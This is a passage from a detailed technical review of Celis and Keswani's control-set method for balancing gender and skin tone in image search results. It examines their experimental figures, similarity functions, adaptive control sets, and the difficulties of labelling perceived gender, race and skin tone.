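QS-balanced raised the anti-stereotypical share from Google's 0.30 to 0.45, but only part of this increase came from the control set. Selecting by relevance alone reached 0.35, because it uses a different image pool and selection rule from Google's. The fairest estimate of the control set's effect is therefore the increase from 0.35 to 0.45, which is still clear. No competing method without a control set exceeded 0.39.

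QS-balanced hardly changed the representation of skin tones. Dark-skinned people appeared in 17% of its pictures and 16% of Google's, a difference well within chance for 96 occupations. Celis and Keswani note that the share varied less between occupations than in Google's results, but this happens whenever the results for different jobs become more alike. With the control set alone, the variation was zero because every query returns the same 50 pictures.

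The small skin-tone effect can't be due only to a shortage of dark-skinned people in the collection, which is the explanation they give. The collection has 992 pictures with a dark-skin label, and 25 would fill half of a result set. Yet with the query switched off, the share of dark-skinned people in the results was still 15%, so the similarity function must be picking up skin tone poorly.

Most of the change in gender balance was among fair-skinned people. Fair-skinned people of the anti-stereotypical gender rose from 24% of the labelled pictures in Google's results to 37% with QS-balanced, and dark-skinned people of that gender rose from 5% to 8%. Pictures of this last group were in short supply. For the 35 occupations where Google had shown none of them, the algorithm had to use pictures from other occupations.

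### Results for CelebA

On the celebrity faces, QS-balanced raised the anti-stereotypical share from 0.08 to 0.23 and lowered accuracy from 93% to 88%. For "smiling", the 50 most relevant pictures all showed women. With the control set, about a third showed men (the paper gives both 32% and 36%), close to men's 34% share of smiling celebrities in the collection. For "receding hairline", the share of women rose from 12% to 38%.

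The average stays far below one half partly because many of the queries describe attributes associated with one gender. For "mustache" and "wearing lipstick", every picture still showed the usual gender with the control set. This failure is reasonable because the query scores for these attributes differ so much between women and men that the control set cannot outweigh the difference at α = 0.5.

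The classifier method with equal halves had no such flexibility. For five attributes, including "mustache" and "goatee", the share of women in the collection rounds to zero, so up to half of the pictures the method returned had to be wrong. Those five queries could account for around half of its 13-point loss in accuracy. Celis and Keswani take this result as an argument for using control sets as soft constraints, which can be relaxed when the collection has no suitable pictures. A search engine could also leave such queries unbalanced, which would make the classifier method look much better.

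The classifier's perfect score for balance is also doubtful. The classifier was 95% accurate on CelebA, and the appendix says that the evaluation used the true gender labels. But the pictures that best match "mustache" among those the classifier marked female would mostly be men it had misclassified. An exactly even gender split for all 37 queries would make more sense if the evaluation had used the classifier's own labels.

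### Why balancing by classifier failed on occupations

On the occupation pictures, the classifier got about 30% of genders wrong, and balancing by its labels barely raised the anti-stereotypical share (0.36, against 0.35 for relevance alone). A short calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose that 35 of 100 relevant pictures show the rarer gender and that the classifier mislabels 30% of each gender. It then marks 44 pictures as the rarer gender, but only 24.5 of them (56%) are. Of the 56 it marks as the common gender, 10.5 (19%) show the rarer one. Taking half of the results from each group gives an anti-stereotypical share of about 37%.

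With an error rate of 5%, the same calculation gives 47%, slightly more than QS-balanced achieved. The experiment therefore shows that an inaccurate classifier is a poor basis for balancing, but it doesn't support Celis and Keswani's broader conclusion that automatic classification is unreliable for this purpose. Their other objections to classifiers, such as that they reduce gender to two categories, don't depend on the error rate.

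The square-root method may have had a different problem. Lin and Bilmes's rule picks the set with the highest total, but Celis and Keswani used distances, where lower is better, and picked the set with the lowest total. Two pictures with a distance of 1 each then add √2, or about 1.4, to the total if they show the same gender, and 2 if they show different genders. The rule as printed would therefore favour pictures of the same gender, which could explain why this method did no better than relevance alone on either collection.

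### Changing the control set and the trade-off parameter

If control sets work as intended, changing their make-up should change the results. Celis and Keswani drew new sets from the parliamentary portraits with different shares of women, and the share of women in the results rose with the share in the set. The same happened on CelebA, and for dark-skinned people in the occupation results. Dark-skinned women also appeared more often, but apparently not beyond their share of the whole collection. These experiments are the best evidence that the control set causes the change, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

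Control sets of 100 to 200 pictures had no statistically significant advantage over the small ones. The source of the pictures mattered more, since the sets made for occupations did poorly on CelebA. Srinivasan and colleagues see the need to design a new control set for every new collection as the method's main practical flaw.

The trade-off from raising α differed between the two collections. On CelebA, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increased the anti-stereotypical share by 15 points and reduced accuracy by 5. Raising it to 1 increased the share by another 26 points but reduced accuracy by another 66. For occupations, the share rose by 10 points in the first step and only 3 in the second, while similarity fell by about the same amount in both steps.

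Celis and Keswani also varied the number of pictures shown from 2 to 50. On occupations, both of their algorithms had a higher anti-stereotypical share than all the rivals at every size. For dark-skinned people, Google did better when only a few pictures were shown, which is a drawback in practice because the top results get a lot of attention.

### The best of four control sets

The main tables report the best of the four control sets. For occupations, this was one of the two random draws from the parliamentary portraits. Celis and Keswani chose the best set using the same pictures that they used for the final scores, so the scores are likely to be somewhat too high. If four sets differed only by luck, the best would on average do about one standard deviation better than a typical one.

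The choice of control set probably matters little for gender. All four sets made the occupation results more balanced than Google's, and they performed about equally well on CelebA. The choice matters more for skin tone, where the best set was clearly better than the others but still beat Google by only one percentage point. A typical control set might well have shown fewer dark-skinned people than Google does.

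### Does a higher anti-stereotypical share mean more women?

Compared with Google's results for occupations, QS-balanced raised the anti-stereotypical share from 30% to 45% but lowered the average share of women from 45% to 35%.

Both can be true because the anti-stereotypical share counts women in some jobs and men in others. Men are the majority in 52 of the 96 occupations and women in the other 44. Let m be the average share of women in the results for the first group and f their share in the second:

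overall share of women = (52 × m + 44 × f) / 96

anti-stereotypical share = (52 × m + 44 × (1 − f)) / 96

Two published averages are enough to solve for m and f. The solutions are accurate only to about one percentage point because the published figures are rounded.

| Method | Women in results for male-dominated jobs | Women in results for female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own results | 27% | 66% |
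| QS-balanced | 32% | 39% |
| MMR-balanced | 36% | 45% |

QS-balanced raised the share of women in the results by about 5 percentage points for jobs like engineer and lowered it by about 27 points for jobs like nurse. About five sixths of the gain in the anti-stereotypical share therefore came from replacing women with men. In jobs where most workers are women, most of the people pictured were now men. In Kay and colleagues' terms, the method reduced stereotype exaggeration but worsened the under-representation of women.

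The control set had equal numbers of women and men, so the shortage of women must come from the matching. The run that used the control set alone, without a query, confirms this. It returned the same 50 pictures for every job, and about 30% of them must have been women, because no other mix fits the published average (0.48) and spread between occupations (0.20).

That run scored 0.48, the highest on the occupation pictures, but an average of this kind is unreliable on its own. It combines the share of women in one group of jobs with the share of men in the other, so a search engine that returned only men for every occupation would score 44/96, or 0.46, which is higher than QS-balanced. The published results are nowhere near that extreme, because such an engine's scores would vary enormously between occupations, while QS-balanced had a small spread (0.17). Still, the average should be reported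 with the share of women in each group. MMR-balanced had shares closer to one half than QS-balanced in both groups, although it varied more from job to job.

### What the loss of similarity means

With QS-balanced, similarity dropped from 0.48 to 0.38, which Celis and Keswani consider not very large. The drop is about half of the difference between a search that uses the query and one that doesn't, since relevance alone scores 0.47 and the control set alone, which ignores the query, scores 0.30.

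It is unclear which reference pictures these scores are based on. According to a footnote, they are hand-verified pictures from outside the collection, but according to the appendix, they are Google's own top ten results from within it. If the appendix is right, the measure favours Google, because comparing each of the ten pictures with itself would raise Google's average by about 0.01. Relevance alone should by construction have the highest similarity in the table, but Google and MMR both score slightly higher, so the scoring must have differed in some way from the ranking.

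Google's top results mostly follow the stereotype, so a picture that goes against it resembles fewer of the references and may score lower, even though the method is meant to add such pictures. This penalty is probably small. If seven of ten references show the stereotypical gender, and pictures of the same gender are 0.2 more similar than pictures of different genders, an anti-stereotypical picture scores 0.08 lower than a stereotypical one. Raising the share of anti-stereotypical pictures by 15 percentage points would then lower the average score by 0.012, compared with the actual drop of 0.10.

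Most of the loss must therefore come from something other than gender, possibly the style of the control set. Parliamentary portraits would draw the results towards plain head-and-shoulders photographs and away from pictures of kitchens and building sites. Celis and Keswani found that the pictures chosen by their two algorithms were more alike than those chosen by any competing method, which fits this explanation.

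Nobody showed users the results, so whether they would mind is unknown. The paper also counts how many of the chosen pictures came from the occupation searched for, but the researchers call this a poor measure because some occupations, such as doctors and pharmacists, look alike. The accuracy figures for CelebA are easier to interpret because each picture either has the attribute or doesn't. Accuracy there fell by five points.

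### Later tests on the same pictures

Other researchers have reused the occupation pictures, but mostly to test methods that predict gender. The 2022 survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists only one such use, by Mehrotra and Celis. They allowed for the classifier's uncertainty instead of treating its labels as correct, and raised a fairness score from 0.48 to 0.86 (higher is fairer).

*Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) provides the most informative comparison because it repeats the idea behind the failed classifier baseline with a better predictor. Kong, Yuan and colleagues used CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same embedding space, to judge whether each picture was closer to the male or the female version of the query, and then selected pictures in male-female pairs. Their measure of bias, the gap between the numbers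 of men and women as a fraction of all results, fell from 0.357 to 0.044. The share of an occupation's own Google pictures that the search recovered fell from 46.2% to 42.5%. When they used human raters' gender labels instead of predictions, the gap was zero and the recovered share was 42.4%, so nearly all the loss came from balancing rather than from prediction errors.

These figures can't be compared directly with those of QS-balanced, because the measures and embeddings are different. Kong and colleagues did not include a control-set method in their comparison, and neither did Mehrotra and Celis. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2024) tested on both occupation pictures and CelebA, but it did not include one either. The published results for QS-balanced and MMR-balanced therefore still come from a single team, which used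 embeddings from an object-recognition network that later work has replaced.

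## How can a set of pictures stand for gender or skin tone?

A control set defines gender or skin tone only by example. A picture counts as belonging to a group if the similarity function places it near that group's control images. The attribute a control set represents therefore depends on both its pictures and the similarity function. For example, a picture of a woman in a garden and one of a man in an office differ in gender, setting and probably clothing, and nothing in the pair shows that the user means gender. If the similarity function responds mostly to scenery, a search with this pair would return pictures of gardens and offices.

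### How well does a similarity function separate groups?

The two researchers behind QS-balanced later defined a measure of this. Keswani and Celis (2021), in *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, call it gamma:

gamma = average similarity of two pictures from the same group − average similarity of two pictures from different groups

Suppose a collection has two pictures of women and two of men. The similarity is 0.7 between the women, 0.6 between the men, and 0.3 on average across the four mixed pairs. Gamma is the average similarity within groups minus the average across groups, so here it is 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35. A gamma of 0 means the similarity function does not separate the groups on average.

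Keswani and Celis calculated gamma for the 1,270 portraits in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, using cosine similarity and the same object-recognition network as in the occupation experiments. They grouped skin tones into the lighter and darker halves of a six-point scale. Gamma was about 0.35 for gender and 0.08 for skin tone.

Those numbers are easier to judge with some geometry. Scale every embedding to length 1, which does not affect cosine similarity, and the definition becomes

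gamma = ½ × (distance between the two groups' average embeddings)²

If the embeddings are also centred on their overall average, as is normal in this kind of compression, the gap between women and men accounts for roughly 17% of the variation among the portraits, and the gap between lighter and darker skin for about 4%.

Gamma describes averages, so an individual picture can still be more similar to the wrong group. For a method that estimates how balanced a collection is, Keswani and Celis prove that averaging a picture's similarity over many control images makes such errors rarer, and that the number of control images needed grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. QS-balanced instead ranks candidates against one control image at a time, so a chance resemblance, such as a similar jacket, can decide which picture it selects.

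### Why did the results for skin tone barely change?

The shortage of dark-skinned people in the occupation collection can't be the only reason. The low gamma suggests that the similarity function is also a cause, because 46.4% of the people in the parliamentary portraits have darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled these portraits in *Gender Shades* to test commercial gender classifiers.

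The occupation results support the same conclusion. Dark-skinned people appear in about one in six of the pictures with a skin-tone label, so the 15% returned using the control set alone is no better than picking pictures at random.

The function must respond to skin tone to some extent, since control sets with more dark-skinned people did bring more of them into the results. But the shortage of dark-skinned people in the collection makes a weak function look worse. Suppose that one picture in six shows a dark-skinned person and that a picture is twice as likely to land near a control image if the skin tones match. Dark-skinned people would then appear in 29% of the pictures near a dark-skinned control image and 9% of those near a fair-skinned one. An evenly split control set would give about 19%, hardly more than the collection's 17%. If matching pictures were ten times as likely to land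 nearby, the share would be 34%, still below half because of the shortage, but high enough to show that the control set was clearly having an effect.

Celis and Keswani expect better results from a richer collection. In this example, a collection with equal numbers of both groups would give 50% even with the weak function. But a random draw would too, so that result would be little evidence that the control set works.

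Replacing the similarity function may not be simple. In a first attempt to adapt the network, Celis and Keswani retrained a small part of it and saw no improvement. A function trained to follow human judgments would presumably put gender ahead of skin tone. Srinivasan and colleagues showed raters 100 sets of three pictures in which one person differed from the others in gender and another differed in skin tone. The raters picked the person of a different gender as the odd one out in 81 sets, and the person with a different skin tone in only 11.

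### Adaptive control sets

A better choice of control images can partly make up for a weak function. Keswani and Celis build what they call adaptive control sets as follows:

1. Take a modest number of labelled pictures. For the parliamentary portraits, they used 200.
2. Score each picture by its average similarity to its own group minus its average similarity to the other group.
3. Within each group, repeatedly add the picture with the highest score after a penalty for its similarity to the closest picture already chosen.
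4. Stop when the set is full, with half of the places for each group. Their sets had 50 pictures.

The penalty in step 3 comes from MMR. Keswani and Celis report that the diversity control sets raised gamma from 0.35 to 0.96 for gender and from 0.08 to 0.34 for skin tone.

The gender figure of 0.96 can't be right if it measures, as defined, the separation between the control images and portraits in general. By the formula above, a gamma of 0.35 puts the average woman and the average man 0.84 apart. No control set can push the average separation above that, even if every female control image were the exact opposite of every male one. The 0.96 may instead measure how well the control images separate from one another. In that case, their separation from portraits in general is at most the square root of the product of the old and new figures, or 0.58 for gender and 0.16 for skin tone. That would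 still be a substantial improvement, but skin tone would remain much harder to separate than gender.

When Keswani and Celis used adaptive sets to estimate the mix of people in a collection, the estimates varied less from one trial to the next, but their average no longer matched the true mix. They attribute the mismatch to the selection method, which does not give a random sample of either group.

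### What happens to a woman with short hair?

Step 2 scores pictures by how typical they look. A woman with short hair and a dark suit may resemble the men's portraits about as much as the women's, which gives her a score near zero. The penalty for similarity can help her, because she looks less like the women already chosen than another long-haired woman would. If a long-haired woman scores 0.6 and has a similarity of 0.5 to a chosen picture, she ends up with 0.1. A short-haired woman who scores 0.1 ranks higher only if her similarity to the chosen women is below 0.

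Keswani and Celis acknowledge that a set chosen this way for gender may leave out transgender people, and they recommend checking and adjusting the sets by hand. They do not report how many short-haired women or long-haired men their adaptive sets contained. They had few to choose from in the parliamentary portraits. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, point out that almost no light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair and very few men have long hair.

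Hair length affects how software classifies gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated artificial faces in matched series, changing one attribute at a time, and asked people how they perceived each one. When they ran two gender classifiers on the faces, hair length, age and facial hair affected the errors, but skin colour did not. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also names hairstyle as a main reason classifiers make more errors on women than on men. A general similarity function isn't trained to classify gender, but it compares the same photographs and probably responds to some of the same cues.

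QS-balanced could keep people with an unusual appearance out of the results, because it goes through the control images in turn and favours candidates close to the current one. Suppose all candidates fit the query equally well, typical women are at a distance of 0.2 from the female control image, and typical men are at 0.2 from the male one. A short-haired woman at 0.6 from the female image and 0.4 from the male one would lose to the typical women in one turn and to the typical men in the other. The results would have equal numbers of women and men, but all of them would look conventional. If she fitted the query much better than the others, the algorithm might choose her, but it would match her to the male control image and give her a place meant for a man.

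Adding images of short-haired women to the control set helps only if the similarity function places other short-haired women near them. If it places men near them instead, the added images will bring in more men.

### Backgrounds, clothes and countries

A similarity function can separate women from men without relying on their faces or bodies. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict the gender label of people in two large photo collections, then repeated the training with parts of the pictures hidden. The table shows the results for one collection, COCO. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random picture of a woman as more female than a random picture of a man, so guessing gives 50%.

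| What the network had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person without the background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline blanked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| A white silhouette on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Only the size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% |
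| Only the picture's average colour | 58.0% |

Objects such as skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair driers with women. Women also filled more of the picture, 18% on average compared with 13% for men. Meister and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what a "gender" prediction refers to, because it could be based on a running pose or an umbrella. Their networks were trained to find gender cues, so the scores show which cues the pictures contain, not how much weight a general similarity function gives them.

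Celis and Keswani's advice to choose control images that are alike except in the attribute deals with part of this problem. For embeddings of length 1,

similarity(I, woman) − similarity(I, man) = I · (woman − man)

If the two control images have the same background, it cancels out in the subtraction and doesn't affect which of them is closer to image I. This holds only to the extent that the embedding distinguishes background from gender. QS-balanced skips the subtraction and ranks pictures by their closeness to each control image separately, so the shared background still affects the ranking.

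Embeddings mix information about people with information about the setting. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to remove everything unrelated to people, including a step aimed specifically at backgrounds, and reduced an embedding from 1,408 numbers to 12. They then tested how well simple classifiers could still tell pictures apart. The score fell from 97% to 91% for differences between people, such as a female and a male doctor, and from 96% to 80% for differences in setting, such as indoors and outdoors, so a lot of information about the setting remained.

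Clothing can matter more than skin tone when people judge how different others look. In all 12 sets of three people where one wore a hijab and the other two wore Western clothes, Srinivasan and colleagues' raters consistently picked the hijab wearer as the most different. In two further sets, the hijab counted for more than a difference in skin tone. If the only dark-skinned woman in a control set wears a headscarf, the images selected for their similarity to hers may show headscarves.

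*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that the parliamentary portraits are uniform in pose, lighting and expression, which should make them good control images, but skin tone in them nearly coincides with country. In Buolamwini and Gebru's labels, every member from Senegal and Rwanda has darker skin, compared with 1% of Finns and no Icelanders. Each parliament publishes its own photographs, so any differences in backdrop, camera or formal dress between countries will look like differences in skin tone. These may account for part of the gamma of 0.08, in which case the function is even less sensitive to skin tone than that value implies. A fairer test would use only the South African members, of whom about 346 have darker skin and 91 lighter skin.

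Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that when Muthukumar then altered only the skin type in the portraits, a classifier's answers changed little. Something correlated with skin tone in these pictures, such as hair length, probably causes much of the gap.

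Matched artificial faces like those of Balakrishnan and colleagues could serve as control images that differ in one attribute, but they have their own confounds. The image generator tended to produce white-looking faces because of its training data. Changing one attribute could also shift others, so the researchers needed human raters to check what had changed.

### Which pictures should a control set come from?

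Control images must also be the same kind of picture as those in the collection. Keswani and Celis formally assume that, within each group, the control images and the collection follow the same distribution. The women in the control set should therefore look like a random sample of the women in the collection, although the proportions of women and men can differ. Using full-length photographs as controls for a collection of portraits would break this assumption. Celis and Keswani warn that a visible age gap between the control set and the collection also makes the comparison less accurate, which is a concern with parliamentarians, most of whom are middle-aged.

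The requirement that a control set resemble the collection conflicts with the advice to keep everything except the attribute alike. If many women in the collection are pictured in hospitals, a random sample of them will include hospital scenes, which then become part of how the control set represents women. A matched set of plain portraits avoids this but no longer resembles the collection.

The experiments don't settle which requirement matters more. On the celebrity faces, control images from the same source did best. On the occupation pictures, which came from Google, parliamentary portraits did better than control sets picked from Google, although one of the Google sets led to slightly more women in the results.

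### Does the method work without labels?

Celis and Keswani say that their approach does not require labels for images at any point, but this is true only of the collection, where nobody has to sort 9,600 occupation pictures into women and men. Picking a control set by hand means judging gender and skin colour for every picture, and the control sets they sampled at random relied on labels that other people had already made. For the parliamentary portraits, Buolamwini and Gebru's team had judged gender from names, titles and photographs, and a dermatologist had decided the skin types.

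Even so, people have to judge only 24 pictures instead of 9,600. Keswani and Celis acknowledge that control images need labels, and their adaptive sets require a pool of 200 to 500 labelled pictures to choose from.

Labels are also needed to check the results. Celis and Keswani used the labels from their survey to compare control sets and values of α, and they list the difficulty of evaluating the method without labels as one of its main weaknesses. As an alternative, they suggest having people rate how diverse the chosen pictures look, which still relies on human judgment.

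QS-balanced calculates the distances between pictures and control images. These distances are enough to classify each picture by giving it the group of its nearest control image, which is a standard method, but the algorithm never does this. A picture can enter the results through any control image, and the algorithm stores no record of anyone's supposed gender or skin tone, which is an advantage for privacy. However, misreadings still affect the results, and they are harder to find without a list of labels to check.

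Other "label-free" methods also depend on human judgments. Srinivasan and colleagues call their method label-free, as it doesn't need a label for each picture. To build it, they asked 18 experts which attributes mattered, generated phrases about people from the answers and used these phrases to decide which parts of an embedding to keep. Raters in four regions then judged 30,000 sets of three pictures. The experts prioritised gender expression, body type, disability, nationality, age, religion and sexual orientation, but not skin tone.

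## Which categories of gender and race can be read from a picture?

The people who label control images and check the results almost always work from the photograph alone. A label such as "female" or "Black" can describe either how someone looks in a picture or a fact about that person's life, and the two may differ.

### Gender identity, presented gender and the binary label

Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which a viewer can only guess. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) describes a traditional Western view of gender as binary, unchangeable and visible in the body. Transgender people don't fit this view because their gender differs from the one others expect based on the sex they were assigned at birth. Some are women or men, while others are non-binary, meaning their gender is not exclusively male or female.

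Suppose a search for "engineer" returns a photograph of a non-binary person with long hair and a blouse, and all three raters mark it as female. The person's presented gender is female, but their gender identity is non-binary, which the dataset has no category for. If the raters take a trans man for a woman, the dataset has the right category, but they choose the wrong one. Neither error would lower the agreement between raters, which measures only whether they had the same impression.

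Keyes cites sociologists who found that people judge gender from posture, dress and voice, and then justify the judgment with physical features.

Gender-recognition software mostly follows the traditional view. Keyes examined 58 research papers on it, and according to Vice, more than 90% of them treated gender as binary and more than 70% as unchangeable. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested five commercial services on 2,450 Instagram portraits of people who had stated their own gender. The face-analysis services did consistently worse on transgender people, and none could classify anyone as non-binary.

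### Race, ethnicity, ancestry and skin tone

Ancestry is where a person's forebears came from. An ethnic group typically shares a language, a culture or a history. Race is a social classification whose rules change with time and place. Skin tone is a matter of colour. Each can vary while another stays the same:

- **Race and ancestry.** Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, note that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil, although their face and forebears are the same in both countries.
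- **Race and ethnicity.** Some peoples of Northeast India belong to the "South Asian" category by geography, but many viewers would place them in "East Asian" by appearance.
- **Race and skin tone.** A man from southern India and a man from Nigeria can have the same skin tone. A control set chosen for dark skin could therefore show no Black people at all.
- **Skin tone and its appearance in a picture.** Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, warn that under intense light a person with the darkest tone on a ten-point scale can look like the third lightest.

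Researchers sometimes conflate skin tone with race. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that labelled skin tone and found four that used racial terms as labels, including "Asian-skin" and "Yellows". Celis and Keswani conflate the two more mildly by plotting the share of dark-skinned people in the results for each occupation against the share of Black workers in it. Their "dark" group probably includes many people whom the US labour statistics do not count as Black.

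### The argument for using only what is visible

Celis and Keswani deliberately balance presented gender and skin tone. They argue that a page of chief executives who all look like men will reinforce the stereotype whatever their gender identities. If so, true labels would be irrelevant as well as hard to obtain. The experiments with mock result pages support this, since viewers' estimates shifted when the researchers changed only the pictures.

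A similar argument applies to race. Khan and Fu cite a 2020 paper by Hanna and colleagues, which argues that researchers cannot simply drop racial categories, because the race others perceive a person to be affects that person's life. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites research linking perceived skin tone to wages, education and health. It recommends self-reported labels for studying how a system treats its users' identities, and labels from outside raters for studying how it handles appearance.

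This is a good argument for measuring what a page shows, but it depends on all viewers seeing much the same thing. Celis and Keswani's raters were all in the United States, while people use image search worldwide, and a page that looks racially mixed to someone in Chicago may not look mixed to someone in São Paulo. The argument also doesn't cover unfairness to the people pictured, or to those whose pictures never appear.

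### Misgendering and people outside the binary

The most direct objection is that raters assign people a gender that is not theirs. Researchers can reply that they are recording an impression and publishing only totals. This reply is stronger for studies that count pictures than for systems that act on individuals, such as the proposed software Keyes describes that would raise an alarm when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. But other teams can reuse the labels. Some have since tested gender prediction on the occupation pictures, and a later study can easily treat a label that meant "looks male to US raters" as "male".

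A second objection is that using only two gender categories erases non-binary people. Celis and Keswani acknowledge that treating gender as binary is inaccurate and restrictive. In their counts, a non-binary person appears as a man, a woman or a picture without a usable label. The anti-stereotypical share has no category for non-binary people either, because it counts only the rarer of two genders.

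Giving raters a third option would not solve this. No particular appearance makes someone non-binary, so raters would probably choose that option for androgynous-looking people, many of whom are women or men. Self-description, as in the Instagram portraits, is a better source where it exists. The argument from visibility does not help here, because if viewers cannot tell from a photograph that someone is non-binary, no choice of photographs will show them that non-binary people work as engineers, although a caption could.

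### Race as a visual fact

According to Khan and Fu, a 2020 survey of image datasets, also led by Scheuerman, found that most define racial categories loosely or not at all. Annotators look at a face and assign it a race, and later users treat that label as a property of the face. Khan and Fu also cite Benthall and Haynes, who argue that even work on fairness can reinforce racial categories by using them, and recommend replacing them. The main reply to this argument is Hanna and colleagues' point about how others treat people.

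Many researchers have turned to skin tone instead, because raters can compare a face with a colour chart. Barrett and colleagues agree that it suits software that processes only appearance, but they object to treating it as neutral. In the United States, lighter- and darker-skinned Black people have been treated differently since the time of slavery. Skin tone is also less informative than race, because it can show that a page contains only light-skinned people, but not whether any of the darker-skinned people are Black or Indigenous.

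### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick published his scale in 1975 to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light. It had four types, based on skin, hair and eye colour and on a history of sunburn. Types V and VI came later, to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Critics say the scale is still skewed towards light skin. Using it on photographs also changes its purpose, because a rater can't tell how easily the person burns.

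The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, to represent a wider range of people. It has ten tones, shown as flat colours or shaded spheres. Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, consider ten a compromise, since the older 36-colour von Luschan chart may be too fine for raters to use reliably. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale*, point out that the method for choosing the Monk scale's ten colours is not public.

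A finer skin-tone scale does not necessarily make raters agree more. Barrett and colleagues had 165 people rate pictures on a continuous slider with either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk colours beneath it. The choice of scale did not significantly affect how well raters agreed, but they agreed more about portraits than about patches of skin. The researchers suggest that faces give useful context but may also lead raters to judge by perceived race, in which case agreement could rise without the ratings becoming more accurate.

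### How well do raters agree?

For the 2019 occupation pictures, Celis and Keswani measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. They calculated it for every pair of raters who had more than five pictures in common, and the mean was 0.58. They do not give separate values for gender and skin tone. If the 0.58 applied to gender alone, with 35% of pictures labelled male, 26% female and 39% neither, chance agreement would be about 34% and observed agreement about 72%.

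Skin tone was hard to label on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and only about 40% of the pictures received a majority label. Celis and Keswani then merged types 1 to 3 into "fair" and types 4 to 6 into "dark", which raised that share to 62%. Merging helps in cases such as three raters choosing types 1, 2 and 3, because all three choices now count as "fair".

Merging has two drawbacks. A set could fill its whole quota of dark-skinned people with type 4 and show nobody darker. Disagreement over whether someone is type 3 or type 4 also now changes which group they are in.

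Later studies report much higher agreement, partly because of the statistics they use. Matias and colleagues had three people label the same 1,000 individuals on the Monk scale. On average, two raters chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone 88% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.935, and the intraclass correlation, the proportion of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the individuals rated, was 0.939.

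These figures are compatible because the 1,000 people included 100 for each of the ten tones, so their real differences were much larger than the raters' errors. The correlation implies a typical error of about 0.7 of a step per rater. Two such raters would pick the same tone about 38% of the time and be within one tone about 87% of the time, almost exactly as observed. If the people's skin tones had typically varied by one step instead of nearly three, the same raters would have had a correlation of about 0.67. Search results in which most people have light skin are closer to this second case.

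Raters also differ systematically by country. Schumann and colleagues asked photographers in India and the United States to rate the same portraits. One person received mostly tones 3 to 5 from the Indian photographers and 5 to 7 from the American ones. In a larger test, trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana agreed closely within each country but differed between countries. The median of all 25 ratings was within one tone of Monk's own label for 18 of 19 people. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten ratings per picture, two from each of five regions, unless the lighting is known to be good. Celis and Keswani used three ratings per picture, all from one country.

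Ratings that agree with Monk's judgment may still differ from the skin's actual colour. Cook and colleagues measured volunteers' skin with a calibrated sensor and had them rate themselves and people in photographs. The ratings seemed to correct for some of the colour differences between photographs, but they also introduced biases related to race. The study tested its own rival scale, built from 2,517 earlier measurements, which produced more accurate ratings. A sensor is of little use for web images because the person is not there to measure.

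### Do racial labels mean the same thing in different datasets?

Khan and Fu compared four collections of faces that researchers use to test software for fairness, all of which have the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a neural network on each collection's labels, to learn how its annotators had assigned them, and then had all four networks label the same faces. The network trained on one collection, BFW, matched 90% of that collection's own labels but only 72% on average in the other three. For FairFace, the largest collection, the figures were 86% and 81%.

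The networks agreed most about faces labelled Black, with an average kappa (in a version for more than two raters) of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Khan and Fu suspect that agreement on Black faces was high because the pictures were a narrow, stereotyped selection. To check, they collected 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups, with two groups per racial category.

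| Category expected from geography | Ethnic groups and agreement between the four networks (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Black | Gambian 0.89, Ethiopian 0.58 |
| White | Icelandic 0.94, Sardinian 0.49 |
| East Asian | Korean 0.96, Filipino 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali 0.70, Balochi 0.35 |

In every category, the networks agreed far more about one group than the other. The exact values are uncertain because there were so few faces per group, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

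It is less clear why the networks disagree. Khan and Fu also trained networks on separate thirds of a single collection, and these usually agreed slightly more with one another than networks trained on different collections. They conclude that annotators of different collections followed conflicting rules. But the thirds of a collection also come from the same sources and show the same kinds of people, so differences in the pictures sampled could also explain the result. For Ethiopians, Khan and Fu themselves suggest a sampling explanation. Most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so collections that draw heavily on American pictures may contain few East Africans.

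Either explanation is a problem for a control set that takes its "Black" images from such a collection. The set could have the right number of Black people and still favour candidates who look Gambian over those who look Ethiopian.

### What the label "Indian" hides

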